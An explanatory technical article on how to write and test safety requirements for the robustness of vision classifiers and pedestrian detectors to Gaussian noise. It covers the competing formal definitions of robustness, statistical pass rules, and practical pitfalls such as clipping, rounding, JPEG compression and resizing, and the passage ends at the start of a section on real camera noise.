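# Testing whether image classifiers and object detectors stay correct under small Gaussian noise

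## The requirement and the test in outline

Cars, drones, medical scanners and factory machines now use computer vision systems to recognise objects in camera images. Even when a fixed camera looks at a still scene, the electronics in its sensor slightly shift the recorded brightness of each point from one frame to the next. Engineers often model these shifts as Gaussian noise, meaning random changes that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A vision system may have to meet a safety requirement that it keep finding the objects it should find when a small amount of this noise enters the image. Testers usually check this by adding fresh noise to the same picture many times and counting how often the system fails.

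### Images, classifiers and detectors

A computer represents a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, called pixel values, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Cameras commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the software around a neural network usually divides them by 255, so that they run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the most the format can hold). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, treat an image as one long list of pixel values. A frame from a standard high-definition video camera has more than six million of them.

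An image classifier takes in this list and returns one label for the whole picture, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 30", from a fixed set. An object detector takes in the same kind of list but returns a list of objects, each with a box given by the coordinates of its corners, a class label, and usually a confidence score. A basic classifier always returns some label, even if it is wrong. A detector's list can hold many objects or none, so it can leave out a person standing in plain view.

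Paterson and colleagues conceptually split the detector's work into finding the boxes and then labelling what is inside them. Either step can go wrong. A detector may overlook a road sign, place it in the wrong position, or box it correctly but confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. Its developers adjusted millions of internal parameters until the outputs matched a large set of labelled examples, rather than writing rules for it to follow. An engineer therefore cannot learn how it treats noise by reading the program, and the practical way to find out is usually to run it.

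To add Gaussian noise of strength σ, the computer draws a separate random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to that value. About 68% of the changes are smaller than σ in either direction, and about 95% are smaller than 2σ. With σ = 0.01, a pixel value of 0.500 might become 0.507 the first time and 0.488 the next. On the camera's scale of 0 to 255, this σ is about two and a half steps, which most people would struggle to see.

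The clean image is the picture before any noise is added, and a noisy copy is the picture after one fresh random draw of noise. Two noisy copies of the same clean image differ in nearly all their pixel values, but they show the same scene with the same people in the same places. So someone has to mark the objects only once, in the clean image, and the marks remain valid for every copy.

### Misses and false alarms

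A false negative, or miss, is an object that is present and that the detector should find but does not. A false positive, or false alarm, is an object that the detector reports although nothing of the kind is there. (How well a box must fit an object before the object counts as found takes a rule of its own.)

In many safety applications, missing an object is the more dangerous error because the rest of the system cannot react to an object it has no record of. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a car whose detector overlooks a stop sign may enter the junction at full speed. Track tests give an idea of how badly a failure to respond to a pedestrian can end. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy on a crosswalk, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting.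 In the results, reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. These tests used whole cars and varied only clothing and light, so they did not measure the effect of noise.

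False alarms are also dangerous, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind or make the following driver swerve suddenly. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), an investigation file from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists 347 reports of possible false braking in Daimler trucks, out of an estimated 250,000 vehicles. Of these reports, 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of such events are very short and slow the truck by about five miles per hour.

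A second file, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), points the other way. It covers about 25,900 reports of Tesla cars that slowed without cause while cruise control or a driver-assistance system was on, typically by 10 to 20 mph within three seconds. NHTSA identified no collisions among them and closed the inquiry in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Reports from owners and manufacturers are not a measured rate, and the two files concern different functions in very different vehicles. Still, the harm from a false alarm evidently depends a good deal on how hard the vehicle brakes, for how long, and what is behind it.

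Which of the two errors is worse also depends on whether a driver is watching. An attentive driver can brake for a pedestrian the detector has missed, but can do little about an emergency stop that has already begun. Without a driver, nobody is there to brake when the detector misses a pedestrian.

Engineers can trade misses for false alarms by changing the confidence threshold above which a detector reports an object. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. A detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would pass any test that counted only misses, so a limit on misses needs a limit on false alarms as well. Paterson and colleagues set both limits for their stop-sign detector. It must find a sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, and the probability that it reports a sign where none exists must stay below 1% in each frame.

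### Performance requirements and robustness requirements

Figures like these belong to a safety requirement, which states what a machine-learned component must do for the system around it to be acceptably safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, gives a widely used procedure for writing such requirements. The procedure starts from the hazards of the whole system, works out what the machine-learned component could contribute to them, and translates that contribution into quantities that an engineer can measure on the model.

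In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derive requirements for a pedestrian detector from the requirement that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. A car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop comfortably on a damp road, so the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. The camera delivers 30 frames a second, and the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame, so an occasional miss is tolerable. They therefore set a limit of one missed frame in five, which they interpret, for the model, as a requirement to avoid false negatives. They had no processing pipeline to measure misses from frame to frame, and left that evidence to future work.

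Hawkins and colleagues insist that the requirements on a model always cover both performance and robustness. Performance is a measured quantity such as classification accuracy. Robustness is the model's ability to keep performing well on inputs that are similar but not identical to its training data. One of their sample performance requirements is an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying any person in a defined area. A matching robustness requirement is that the component "shall identify a person irrespective of their pose with respect to the camera".

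The second example has no number in it, so a tester who found one failure in a thousand poses could not tell whether the component had broken the requirement. Paterson and colleagues do give a number for the stop-sign detector. They first set a performance threshold of 0.90 on mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses, false alarms and the placement of boxes. For robustness, they require the detector to meet the same threshold across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. A robustness requirement of this kind consists of a performance threshold and the conditions under which it must hold.

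A noise requirement has the same form. Its threshold is the tolerated miss rate, the largest chance of a miss that the requirement allows, and its condition is Gaussian noise of a stated strength. Paterson and colleagues name sensor noise among the kinds of variation that a robustness requirement can include, although they do not list it for their stop-sign example. A noise requirement supplements the requirements on weather and lighting but cannot replace them. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof that a network is robust to pixel changes of less than 0.06 on one image is little evidence of how it will behave in rain.

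Gaussian noise is random, so Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, class it with sensor failures rather than with an attacker's intentional changes to an input. An attacker searches for a change that fools the detector and can find one that random noise would almost never produce, so a detector may do well under random noise and still fail under attack.

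### The test in five steps

1. Choose the images. Testers assemble clean images in which someone has marked every object that the detector should find. Hawkins and colleagues require that the developers never see these images, since a team that knows the test set may tune the model to it. It also helps to run the detector once on each clean image. An object that it misses there is already a performance failure, and the noise did not cause it.

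2. Draw the noise. For each clean image the computer produces many noisy copies, each with a fresh draw for every pixel value and all with the same σ. The testers record σ and the settings of the random number generator, so that others can reproduce the copies.

3. Run the detector on every copy, with the same confidence threshold that it will have in use. The point at which the noise enters matters here. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a road-sign system in which a separate stage prepares the camera image first, and may remove sensor noise or reject an image that is too noisy. Noise that testers add after this stage reaches the detector in full. If they add it before, they are testing the two stages together.

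4. Count the misses. For each marked object, the testers count the copies in which the detector failed to find it and divide by the number of copies. The result is an estimate of the miss probability, p: the chance that the detector misses this object on a fresh noisy copy of this image.

5. Apply the rule. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, demands pass/fail criteria for every test case of a component, as Hawkins notes. The testers should fix theirs before they see any counts. The rule has to allow for luck: 8 misses in 1,000 copies is a rate of 0.8%, but a detector whose true miss probability lies somewhat above 1% could easily produce the same count.

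### The example: a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car has a camera and a pedestrian detector. The detector takes colour images of 640 × 640 pixels, a common input size for such models. Each image therefore holds 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 pixel values, and each noisy copy needs one random draw per value. The requirement is that, for each marked pedestrian in each test image, the probability that the detector misses that pedestrian on a fresh noisy copy with noise strength σ = 0.01 shall not exceed 1%. A detector exactly at this limit would miss the pedestrian in 10 of every 1,000 noisy copies on average.

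These values are illustrative and don't come from a standard or a particular vehicle. A real project would have to derive the noise strength from its camera and the tolerated miss rate from its hazard analysis. The 1% limit measures something different from the one frame in five that Gauerhof and colleagues allow and the 5% of frames in the stop-sign requirement. Those allowances apply to successive frames from a moving car, in which distance, angle and light change along with the noise. In the noise test the scene is fixed, and the 1% limits only the misses that occur when the detector is run again on the same pedestrian with new noise.

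## Writing the requirement as a formula

A first draft of a noise requirement might read "the predicted class shall not change under small Gaussian noise". Two competent testers could apply it to the same classifier and reach opposite verdicts. The word "small" needs a number, and the draft also leaves less obvious questions open: whether one changed answer in a million noisy copies breaks the requirement, whether a good result on one image can make up for a bad one on another, and how to treat an image that the classifier got wrong before anyone added noise.

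### Four readings of one sentence

Let x be a clean image, a list of d pixel values, and let f(x) be the class the classifier returns for it. The noise δ is a list of d random numbers, so x + δ is a noisy copy of the image. P_δ is a probability over fresh draws of the noise. P_x and E_x are a probability and an average over images. In principle, these are all the images the system will process in use; in practice, they are the test set. The sentence can mean any of the following.

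| Reading | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with −b ≤ δᵢ ≤ b | No change of up to b in each pixel value alters the answer for this image |
| Single image | P_δ[ f(x + δ) = f(x) ] ≥ 1 − κ | For this image, at most a fraction κ of noisy copies change the answer |
| Average | E_x[ P_δ[ f(x + δ) = f(x) ] ] ≥ 1 − κ | Over all images and copies together, at most a fraction κ of answers change |
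| Share of images | P_x[ P_δ[ f(x + δ) = f(x) ] ≥ 1 − κ ] ≥ 1 − β | All but a fraction β of the images satisfy the single-image formula |

All four appear in the research literature under overlapping names. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, start from the worst-case definition, in which a classifier is robust at a point if every input within a set distance gets the same class. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, study the single-image probability under Gaussian noise. Their term "average-case" is a little confusing because the average is over the noise around one image, not over images. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls the same kind of quantity "probabilistic robustness" and its average over images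 "total statistical robustness". The share of images comes from Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), who use it to score classifiers in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*.

Han and colleagues describe a simple example in which the first two readings give different results. The classifier correctly classifies 99% of the inputs near image A but only 1% of those near image B. A worst-case test labels both images "not robust" because each has a misclassified input nearby. Random noise would almost always cause a misclassification for B but rarely for A.

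### Why "every draw" is too much to ask

No useful classifier can meet a requirement that the predicted class stay the same for every draw of ordinary Gaussian noise.

The bell curve of a normal distribution is above zero everywhere. Because the d noise values are independent, their joint density is a product of d bell curves, so it is positive at every point in the d-dimensional space of possible changes. The noise therefore has a positive probability of landing in any region with positive volume. If a classifier labels one such region of images "speed limit 30" and another "speed limit 60", noise has a positive probability of moving any image into a region with a different label. The chance of an unchanged answer is then below 1 for every image, whatever the value of σ. Only a classifier that gives the same label practically everywhere could keep its answer with probability 1.

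Clipping the noisy pixel values to between 0 and 1 does not help if both labels occupy some volume among the valid images. A computer's random number generator has a largest value it can return, but a safety requirement should not depend on which generator the testers use.

The probability of a change can still be extremely small. For a classifier with two classes and a flat boundary between them, Han and colleagues show that the probability of an unchanged class is exactly Φ(c/σ), where c is the distance from the image to the boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, the probability of a change is about 16% at a distance of 0.01, about 1% at 0.023, and one in a billion at 0.06.

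These distances are much smaller than the noise itself. The example pedestrian detector takes images with 1,228,800 pixel values, so the noise has a length of about σ√d, or 11, which is some 185 times the distance of 0.06. The noise still almost never pushes the image across the boundary, because only the component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component has a standard deviation of just 0.01. The rest moves the image parallel to the boundary. An attacker, however, can choose the direction. If the boundary depends equally on all the pixel values, an attacker can cross it by shifting each of them by 0.00005 in the right direction, about a seventieth of one step on the camera's scale of 0 to 255.

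### Truncated noise and the worst case

One way to set a requirement for "every draw" that a model might be able to meet is to bound the noise, for instance by redrawing any value larger than b in magnitude, which gives a truncated normal distribution. All possible changes then lie in a box that reaches from −b to b in each of the d directions. This differs from the original requirement, which also covered changes outside the box.

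The truncated density is still positive everywhere inside the box, so if the answer stays the same with probability 1, the inputs in the box that would change it have zero volume. Requiring the same answer on "every draw" of truncated noise therefore means requiring worst-case robustness over the whole box, including the corners where an attacker would look, except on a set of probability zero. Robey and colleagues make the same distinction for training when they compare the supremum of the loss, which covers every perturbation, with the essential supremum, which may ignore a set of measure zero.

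For neural networks the exception hardly matters. Their class scores usually vary continuously with the input, so if another class strictly wins at one point in the box, it also wins in a small neighbourhood with positive volume. The only failures that can have probability zero are exact ties between classes. The requirement no longer depends on σ, because the noise must be harmless on every draw, however often that draw occurs. How hard the requirement is depends only on the bound b.

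A single noisy copy that changes class is enough to refute a requirement that noise never change the class, but sampling cannot confirm that requirement. If one draw in a million changes the class, a tester who tries ten thousand noisy copies will find no change 99% of the time. Testers who count misses should therefore use a requirement that allows a certain rate of misses, since that is the only kind their counts can support.

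Robey and colleagues show how much the readings differ on a real network. They took a classifier with standard training and tested it on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), almost the same box as for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 truncated at three standard deviations. For random noise, they drew 100 noisy copies of each image, with the noise uniform over the box rather than Gaussian.

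| What the test asks | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 94.38% of images |
| Right on noisy copies, averaged over all images | 91.31% of copies |
| Right on at least 90% of an image's noisy copies | 86.35% of images |
| Right on at least 95% of an image's noisy copies | 84.20% of images |
| Right on at least 99% of an image's noisy copies | 79.17% of images |
| Right under a deliberate attack within the same box | 1.25% of images |

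A supplier could honestly describe this network as 91% robust or as 1% robust. Even 1% may be too high, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of the remaining images.

The choice of reading also determines which network looks best. A network that Robey and colleagues trained to tolerate most perturbations was right on at least 99% of the noisy copies for 88.55% of the images, but it withstood the attack on only 0.71%. One trained against attacks withstood them on 47.07% of the images and was right on at least 99% of the noisy copies for 82.32%. The second network would score far higher on a worst-case requirement, although the first does better under the random noise that the requirement is about.

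Shrinking the tolerance toward zero also does not lead smoothly to the worst case. Robey and colleagues prove this for the best straight-line classifier in a simplified problem with two bell-shaped clouds of data. When the classifier has to withstand all but a fixed fraction of perturbations, however small that fraction is, its loss in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. If the tolerance is exactly zero, the loss does not vanish. As with the flat boundary above, this is because nearly all random perturbations in high dimensions run nearly parallel to the boundary, and the few that don't cause all of the loss.

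### Unchanged answers and correct answers

The formulas in the first table express prediction preservation by comparing the answer on the noisy image with f(x), the answer on the clean image. The CIFAR-10 scores compare the answer on the noisy image with y, the true label assigned by a person. Replacing f(x) with y can change a perfect score to zero.

Suppose a classifier reads a photograph of a 60 mph sign as 30 mph, and reads all 1,000 noisy copies the same way. Its noisy predictions agree with its clean prediction 100% of the time and with the true label 0% of the time. If the noise instead led it to read half of the copies correctly, agreement with the clean prediction would fall to 50% and agreement with the true label would rise to 50%. Siedel and colleagues note that a change of class may not be a failure if the classifier was wrong to begin with. In some of their experiments, accuracy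 was higher on slightly noisy data than on clean data.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn the two ideas into separate classes of requirement and take the limits for both from experiments on human vision. Prediction preservation requires the answers on changed images to agree with those on the originals. Correctness preservation requires a performance measure, such as accuracy, to be at least as high on the changed images as on the originals. In their worked example, the classifier ResNet50 labels three photographs and six versions of them with altered brightness. It labels one of the three originals and two of the six altered versions correctly, so its accuracy is unchanged and it meets the correctness requirement. However, it fails prediction preservation because it keeps its original answer on only five of the six altered versions,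 and the target, set by its results on the mildest changes, is 100%.

Correctness preservation in this form applies to a set of images as a whole, so if noise spoiled the answer for one image and corrected it for another, the accuracy would not change. Prediction preservation would detect both changes. It also needs no labels, as Hu and colleagues point out, so testers can apply it to any amount of recorded camera footage.

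Published definitions don't always distinguish the true label from the prediction on the clean image. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, gives a formula that uses the true label but explains it as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged". *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the same formula and explanation. One of the classifiers in that paper labels clean images of bowel tissue with an accuracy of 90.68%. On the remaining 9% or so, which it misclassifies, the formula and the explanation can give completely different results. Zhao, who co-wrote both papers, uses the clean prediction in the formula of the 2025 guide.

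Mathematical proofs of robustness have the same limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to come with such proofs, notes that they show that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. To prove correctness, the system would need the true answer while in use.

The true label is the natural reference for a safety requirement, because a pedestrian the detector always misses is in at least as much danger as one it sometimes misses. The example requirement for the pedestrian detector already uses this reference, since it counts misses of people whom someone has marked. If the detector finds a marked pedestrian in the clean image, the true label and the clean-image prediction agree about that pedestrian, so every miss on a noisy copy is both a change and an error. Pedestrians it already misses in the clean image belong in a separate list.

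### Averages and tower robustness

The formula for a share of images contains one probability inside another, and a test adds a third, because a limited number of noisy copies can misrepresent an image's true failure rate. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object that the tolerance κ needs its own justification, and that no finite sample can show for certain whether that rate is below κ. The tester therefore needs a second parameter, α, for the risk of a wrong verdict on an image. The results are then hard to explain and compare, and a developer can raise the score by choosing looser values of κ and α.

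They instead propose a single number, tower robustness, which is the probability that the classifier is right on a randomly chosen image after a random perturbation within the allowed bound. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which the overall probability equals the average of the probabilities for single images. If half the images have a success rate of 100% and the other half 90%, tower robustness is 95%. In the terms used above, it is the average reading with the true label as the reference.

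To guarantee a value, Mu and Lim go back through κ and α. For each image they count the wrong answers among a number of noisy copies and apply an exact binomial test. They work out how likely so few wrong answers would be if the true failure rate were κ, and pass the image only if that likelihood is at most α. Let S be the share of images that pass. Tower robustness is then greater than

(1 − κ) × (S − α) / (1 + α).

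The fraction on the right is a cautious estimate of the share of images that are truly within the tolerance, after allowing for wrong verdicts. Multiplying by 1 − κ counts each of these images at the lowest success rate it could have. All other images count as zero.

They computed such bounds for six networks trained in different ways, on 10,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8/255, a network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues had the best guarantee, at just over 90.6%, though the method had done badly under attack in their own tests. A network trained against attacks came second, at slightly above 80%. A network trained specifically for worst-case proofs had one of the lowest guarantees.

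The method still depends on κ and α. At the default setting of 0.1 for both, the formula cannot exceed 73.6% even if every image passes, so the figure of 90.6% presumably comes from stricter settings, which Mu and Lim also tried. The formula is looser than it needs to be, because the law of total probability allows 1 − α in the denominator, which would raise the ceiling to 90%. The method is still an improvement for anyone who ranks networks. The parameters now affect only the tightness of the guarantee, not the quantity under study, and a developer who wants a better certificate has to make them smaller.

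The objection is weaker against a safety requirement, where each number has its own justification. κ is the tolerated miss rate, which somebody has to derive from the hazard anyway, and the confidence level describes the test rather than the detector. Tower robustness, however, is an average, so it can hide individual bad images.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 marked pedestrians. Detector A misses each of them in 1% of the noisy copies. Detector B never misses 990 of them and always misses the other ten. Both have an average miss rate of 1%, but only detector A meets the requirement of at most 1% for each pedestrian. Detector B violates it for ten pedestrians, who may all be far away or dressed in dark clothes. A driverless car using detector A has another chance to detect a missed pedestrian in the next frame, but a car using detector B may not, because new noise on the same scene leads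 to the same miss.

The results of Robey and colleagues show a milder version of this. Their standard network was right on 91.31% of all noisy copies, only three points below its accuracy on clean images. That average hides the fact that, for at least 15% of the images, the network was right on the clean image but wrong on more than 1% of its noisy copies.

Requiring a low enough average miss probability does limit how many images can have a high one. By Markov's inequality, which Mu and Lim use in their proofs, the share of images with a miss probability of κ or more cannot exceed the average miss probability divided by κ. An average of 0.01% would therefore guarantee that at most 1% of the pedestrians have a miss probability of 1% or higher. This requirement is a hundred times stricter than an average of 1%, but it still allows the detector to always miss a few pedestrians.

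Another option is to average over only the worst cases, a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) applies it to a classifier of handwritten digits, using test samples from several distributions with the same mean and covariance. Samples from a normal distribution produced no errors, and the worst fifth were, on average, safely on the correct side of the boundary. With a t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often, the worst fifth were on the wrong side on average, although typical results still looked acceptable. A requirement therefore has to name the normal distribution as well as σ, because two kinds of noise with the same standard deviation can differ in the rare large values that cause failures.

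### The requirement in structured language

Few engineers write requirements as formulas, and it is easy to make mistakes when writing them in ordinary English. FRET, an open-source tool from NASA, accepts requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET to handle probabilities. Each requirement has up to seven fields in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response.

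The tool was tried on 21 requirements from an industrial partner, RTX, for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. One requires the runway detector, once accurate, to remain accurate for ten time units with a probability above 99%.

| Field | Text in the tool | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | upon accurate | The requirement starts to apply when the detector becomes accurate |
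| Component | RunwayDetector | The part of the system that must comply |
| Probability | with probability > 0.99 | The lower limit on the chance of success |
| Timing | for 10 ticks | How long the response must hold |
| Response | satisfy q_hat = q | The estimate equals the true value |

The scope is empty, so the requirement applies in every mode of operation. The tool translates this sentence into a formula in PCTL*, a probabilistic temporal logic. The core of the formula is P>0.99[G≤10 (q̂ = q)], where G≤10 means "at every time point up to ten ticks from now". The 99% applies to the whole stretch, not to each tick. If errors at different ticks were independent, the detector would have to be right about 99.9% of the time at each tick. The formula compares q̂ with the true value q, so this is a requirement on correctness.

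Mavridou and colleagues place the probability field just before the timing, so that it applies only to what must happen once the condition holds. If the field came at the start of the sentence, the probability would also cover the condition. A detector that always failed could then satisfy the requirement with high probability because the condition rarely arose.

Another RTX requirement shows why such a language is useful. In plain English, it requires a runway intrusion detector to succeed with a probability "greater than 0.99%". Taken literally, this wording would allow the detector to miss 99 intrusions in 100. The structured version gives the probability as 0.9999.

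For the pedestrian detector, a requirement in this language could read "whenever pedestrianMarked PedestrianDetector shall with probability >= 0.99 immediately satisfy pedestrianFound". "Whenever" replaces "upon" because the requirement applies the whole time a marked pedestrian is present, not only when one first appears. The requirement specifies the component, the probability limit and the timing. It has no field for σ, the choice of images or what counts as found, so the definitions of the two variables must include these. The tool also cannot express the share-of-images formula, because it does not yet support one probability inside another. Because of this and other gaps, mostly involving time intervals, the tool could not handle 57 of the 391 requirements in the evaluation.

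The formulas also leave out confidence, because they are meant for model checkers, programs that calculate probabilities exactly from a mathematical model of the system. Nobody has such a model of how a neural network responds to noise, so testers have to estimate the probability from counts, and the requirement has to state how confident they must be in the estimate.

### A complete template

The requirement could take the following form, which leaves none of these choices to the tester. The engineers must fill in the parts in square brackets.

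> For each [object or image] in [named test set], when testers add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation [σ] to every pixel value at [point in the processing chain], limited to [bound] by [rule], the probability over fresh noise draws that [component] fails to give [reference answer] shall not exceed [tolerated rate]. Testers shall treat this as shown only if the [level] upper confidence bound on that probability is no higher than the tolerated rate.

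The words "for each" choose the single-image reading and apply it to the whole test set. An engineer who can accept some bad images would replace them with "for at least [share] of the", and would then have to justify that share. The confidence bound is a limit that testers compute from their counts and that holds for the true probability with the stated confidence. For the pedestrian detector, with illustrative values, the template becomes:

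> Testers add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 to every pixel value of the 640 × 640 image that enters the detector, and redraw any noise value outside ±0.03. For each marked pedestrian in test set 1, the probability over fresh draws of the noise that the detector misses that pedestrian shall not exceed 1%. Testers shall treat this as shown only if the 95% upper confidence bound on that probability is at most 1%.

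## Choosing the strength and the bound of the noise

The completed requirement for the pedestrian detector specifies a noise strength of σ = 0.01 and a limit of ±0.03 on each noise value. A real project would need to justify both numbers and state them precisely enough that two laboratories produce the same noise. Specifying the noise this precisely is harder than it sounds, because engineers use the word "bounding" for three different operations.

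### Redrawing, clipping and limiting the length

Redrawing each noise value that falls outside the limit gives the truncated normal distribution described above. The neural network library PyTorch has a function that does this. About 0.27% of normal draws lie more than 3σ from zero, so the limit of ±0.03 affects about 3,300 of the 1,228,800 noise values in each copy of the example image. The program must redraw these values individually. If it redrew the whole copy instead, it would never finish, because the chance that every value falls inside the limit is less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁰.

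Clipping moves a value outside the limit to the limit itself, so 0.034 becomes 0.030. It changes the same 3,300 values as redrawing, but sets them to exactly −0.03 or 0.03. With a limit of 3σ, the two operations give similar noise. Redrawing lowers the standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.00987, and clipping lowers it to 0.00998. The difference is much larger with a limit of 1σ, where redrawing lowers the standard deviation to 0.0054 and clipping lowers it to 0.0072, with almost a third of all values exactly on the limit. "Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, bounded at 0.01" could therefore describe either kind of noise, although the clipped noise is a third stronger.

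Even a limit of 3σ makes the test slightly easier. Suppose a classifier has a flat decision boundary that depends evenly on many pixels, and unbounded noise changes its answer on 1% of the copies. Redrawing noise values beyond 3σ lowers that rate to 0.92%. A detector just over the tolerated miss rate might pass only because of the limit.

The third operation limits the length of the whole list of noise values, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In an image of this size, the length hardly varies between draws. Each squared value averages σ², so the sum of d of them averages dσ², and their deviations from the average largely cancel. The length is therefore close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 however many pixels there are. For the example detector, the length is about 11.085, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Fewer than one noisy copy in a million has a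 length outside 11.05 to 11.12.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes how, when the number of dimensions d is high, nearly all noisy copies of an image lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius σ√d around the clean image. With σ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values.

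A length limit is therefore a poor way to bound Gaussian noise. For the example detector, practically every draw exceeds a limit of 11.0 and practically none exceeds 11.2. To enforce a limit of 5, a programmer would have to shrink all the noise values together, which amounts to testing with σ = 0.0045. The limit also does little to restrict individual pixels. A single noise value of 0.5, fifty times σ, would increase the length of the noise only from 11.085 to about 11.096. The limit would also have to change with image size, because doubling the width and height doubles the length of the noise at the same σ.

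The remaining choice is the limit on each noise value. The largest of 1,228,800 unbounded values is typically around 5σ, or 0.05. A limit of 6σ would affect only about one noisy copy in 400, so the noise would remain Gaussian for practical purposes. A limit of 3σ makes the noise slightly weaker but confines it to a box half as wide, which helps with any later attempt to prove something about every point in the box.

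### Valid pixel values, rounding and compression

Adding noise can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. Software usually clips the resulting value to the valid range, which is a separate step from clipping the noise. PyTorch's function for adding Gaussian noise clips the result by default. According to its documentation, 8-bit images may overflow without this clipping. For example, a black pixel pushed one step below 0 can come out as 255, the brightest value. The function's default σ is 0.1, so a tester who forgets to set it will add ten times the intended noise.

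Clipping to the valid range weakens the noise in the darkest and brightest parts of the image. If a pixel's value is 0, half of the draws leave it at 0 and the rest increase it. It rises by 0.004 on average, about one step on the camera's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.0058 instead of 0.01. In a night scene, much of the image may be close to black, including a pedestrian in dark clothes, so the noise around that pedestrian is weaker than the stated σ. The clipping is still realistic, because real cameras cannot record negative brightness either.

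Rounding to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image matters little at σ = 0.01, where it raises the standard deviation of the noise only to 0.01006. At σ = 0.001 it would ruin the test by returning 95% of the pixel values to what they were in the clean image, because a change has to exceed half a step to survive rounding. Rounding can also push the noise past the limit of 0.03, which is 7.65 steps, because a value just inside the limit rounds to 8 steps, or 0.0314. The requirement should therefore state whether the limit applies before or after rounding.

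Compression can change the result far more. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C, a public set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including Gaussian noise, at five severities each. The published files are JPEGs, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy images and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise. It labelled 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files, which had the same kind and severity of noise. People can barely see the difference between the two versions.

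The effect also depends on the network. Averaged over the five severities, JPEG compression reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, but an ordinarily trained network's only from 40.3% to 36.6%. A tester who used only the JPEG files would have seen little benefit from training on noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore treats noise in memory and noise on disk as two separate tests. Testers who store noisy copies should use a lossless format. If the vehicle compresses the video before the detector receives it, they should add the noise before compressing, to match the order in the vehicle.

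### Noise before and after resizing

A camera frame is often larger than the detector's input, so software shrinks it first. Suppose it reduces a 1280 × 1280 image to 640 × 640 by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise of strength 0.01 in the large image reaches the detector with a strength of 0.005. If the software instead keeps one pixel from each block, the strength remains 0.01. The same σ at the camera can therefore produce different noise strengths at the detector, depending on the resizing method, which the requirement may not specify.

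Normalisation can also make the noise weaker than intended. For many image classifiers, the software first subtracts an average from the pixel values and divides the result by a typical spread, often around 0.225. Noise of strength 0.01 added after this step corresponds to only 0.00225 on the original scale from 0 to 1. The meaning of σ is therefore unclear unless the report states where in the processing chain the noise is added, which is why the template from the previous section has a slot for it.

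### How real camera noise differs

The Gaussian noise in the requirement has the same strength at every pixel, and each value is independent of all the others. The noise in a typical camera image has neither property.

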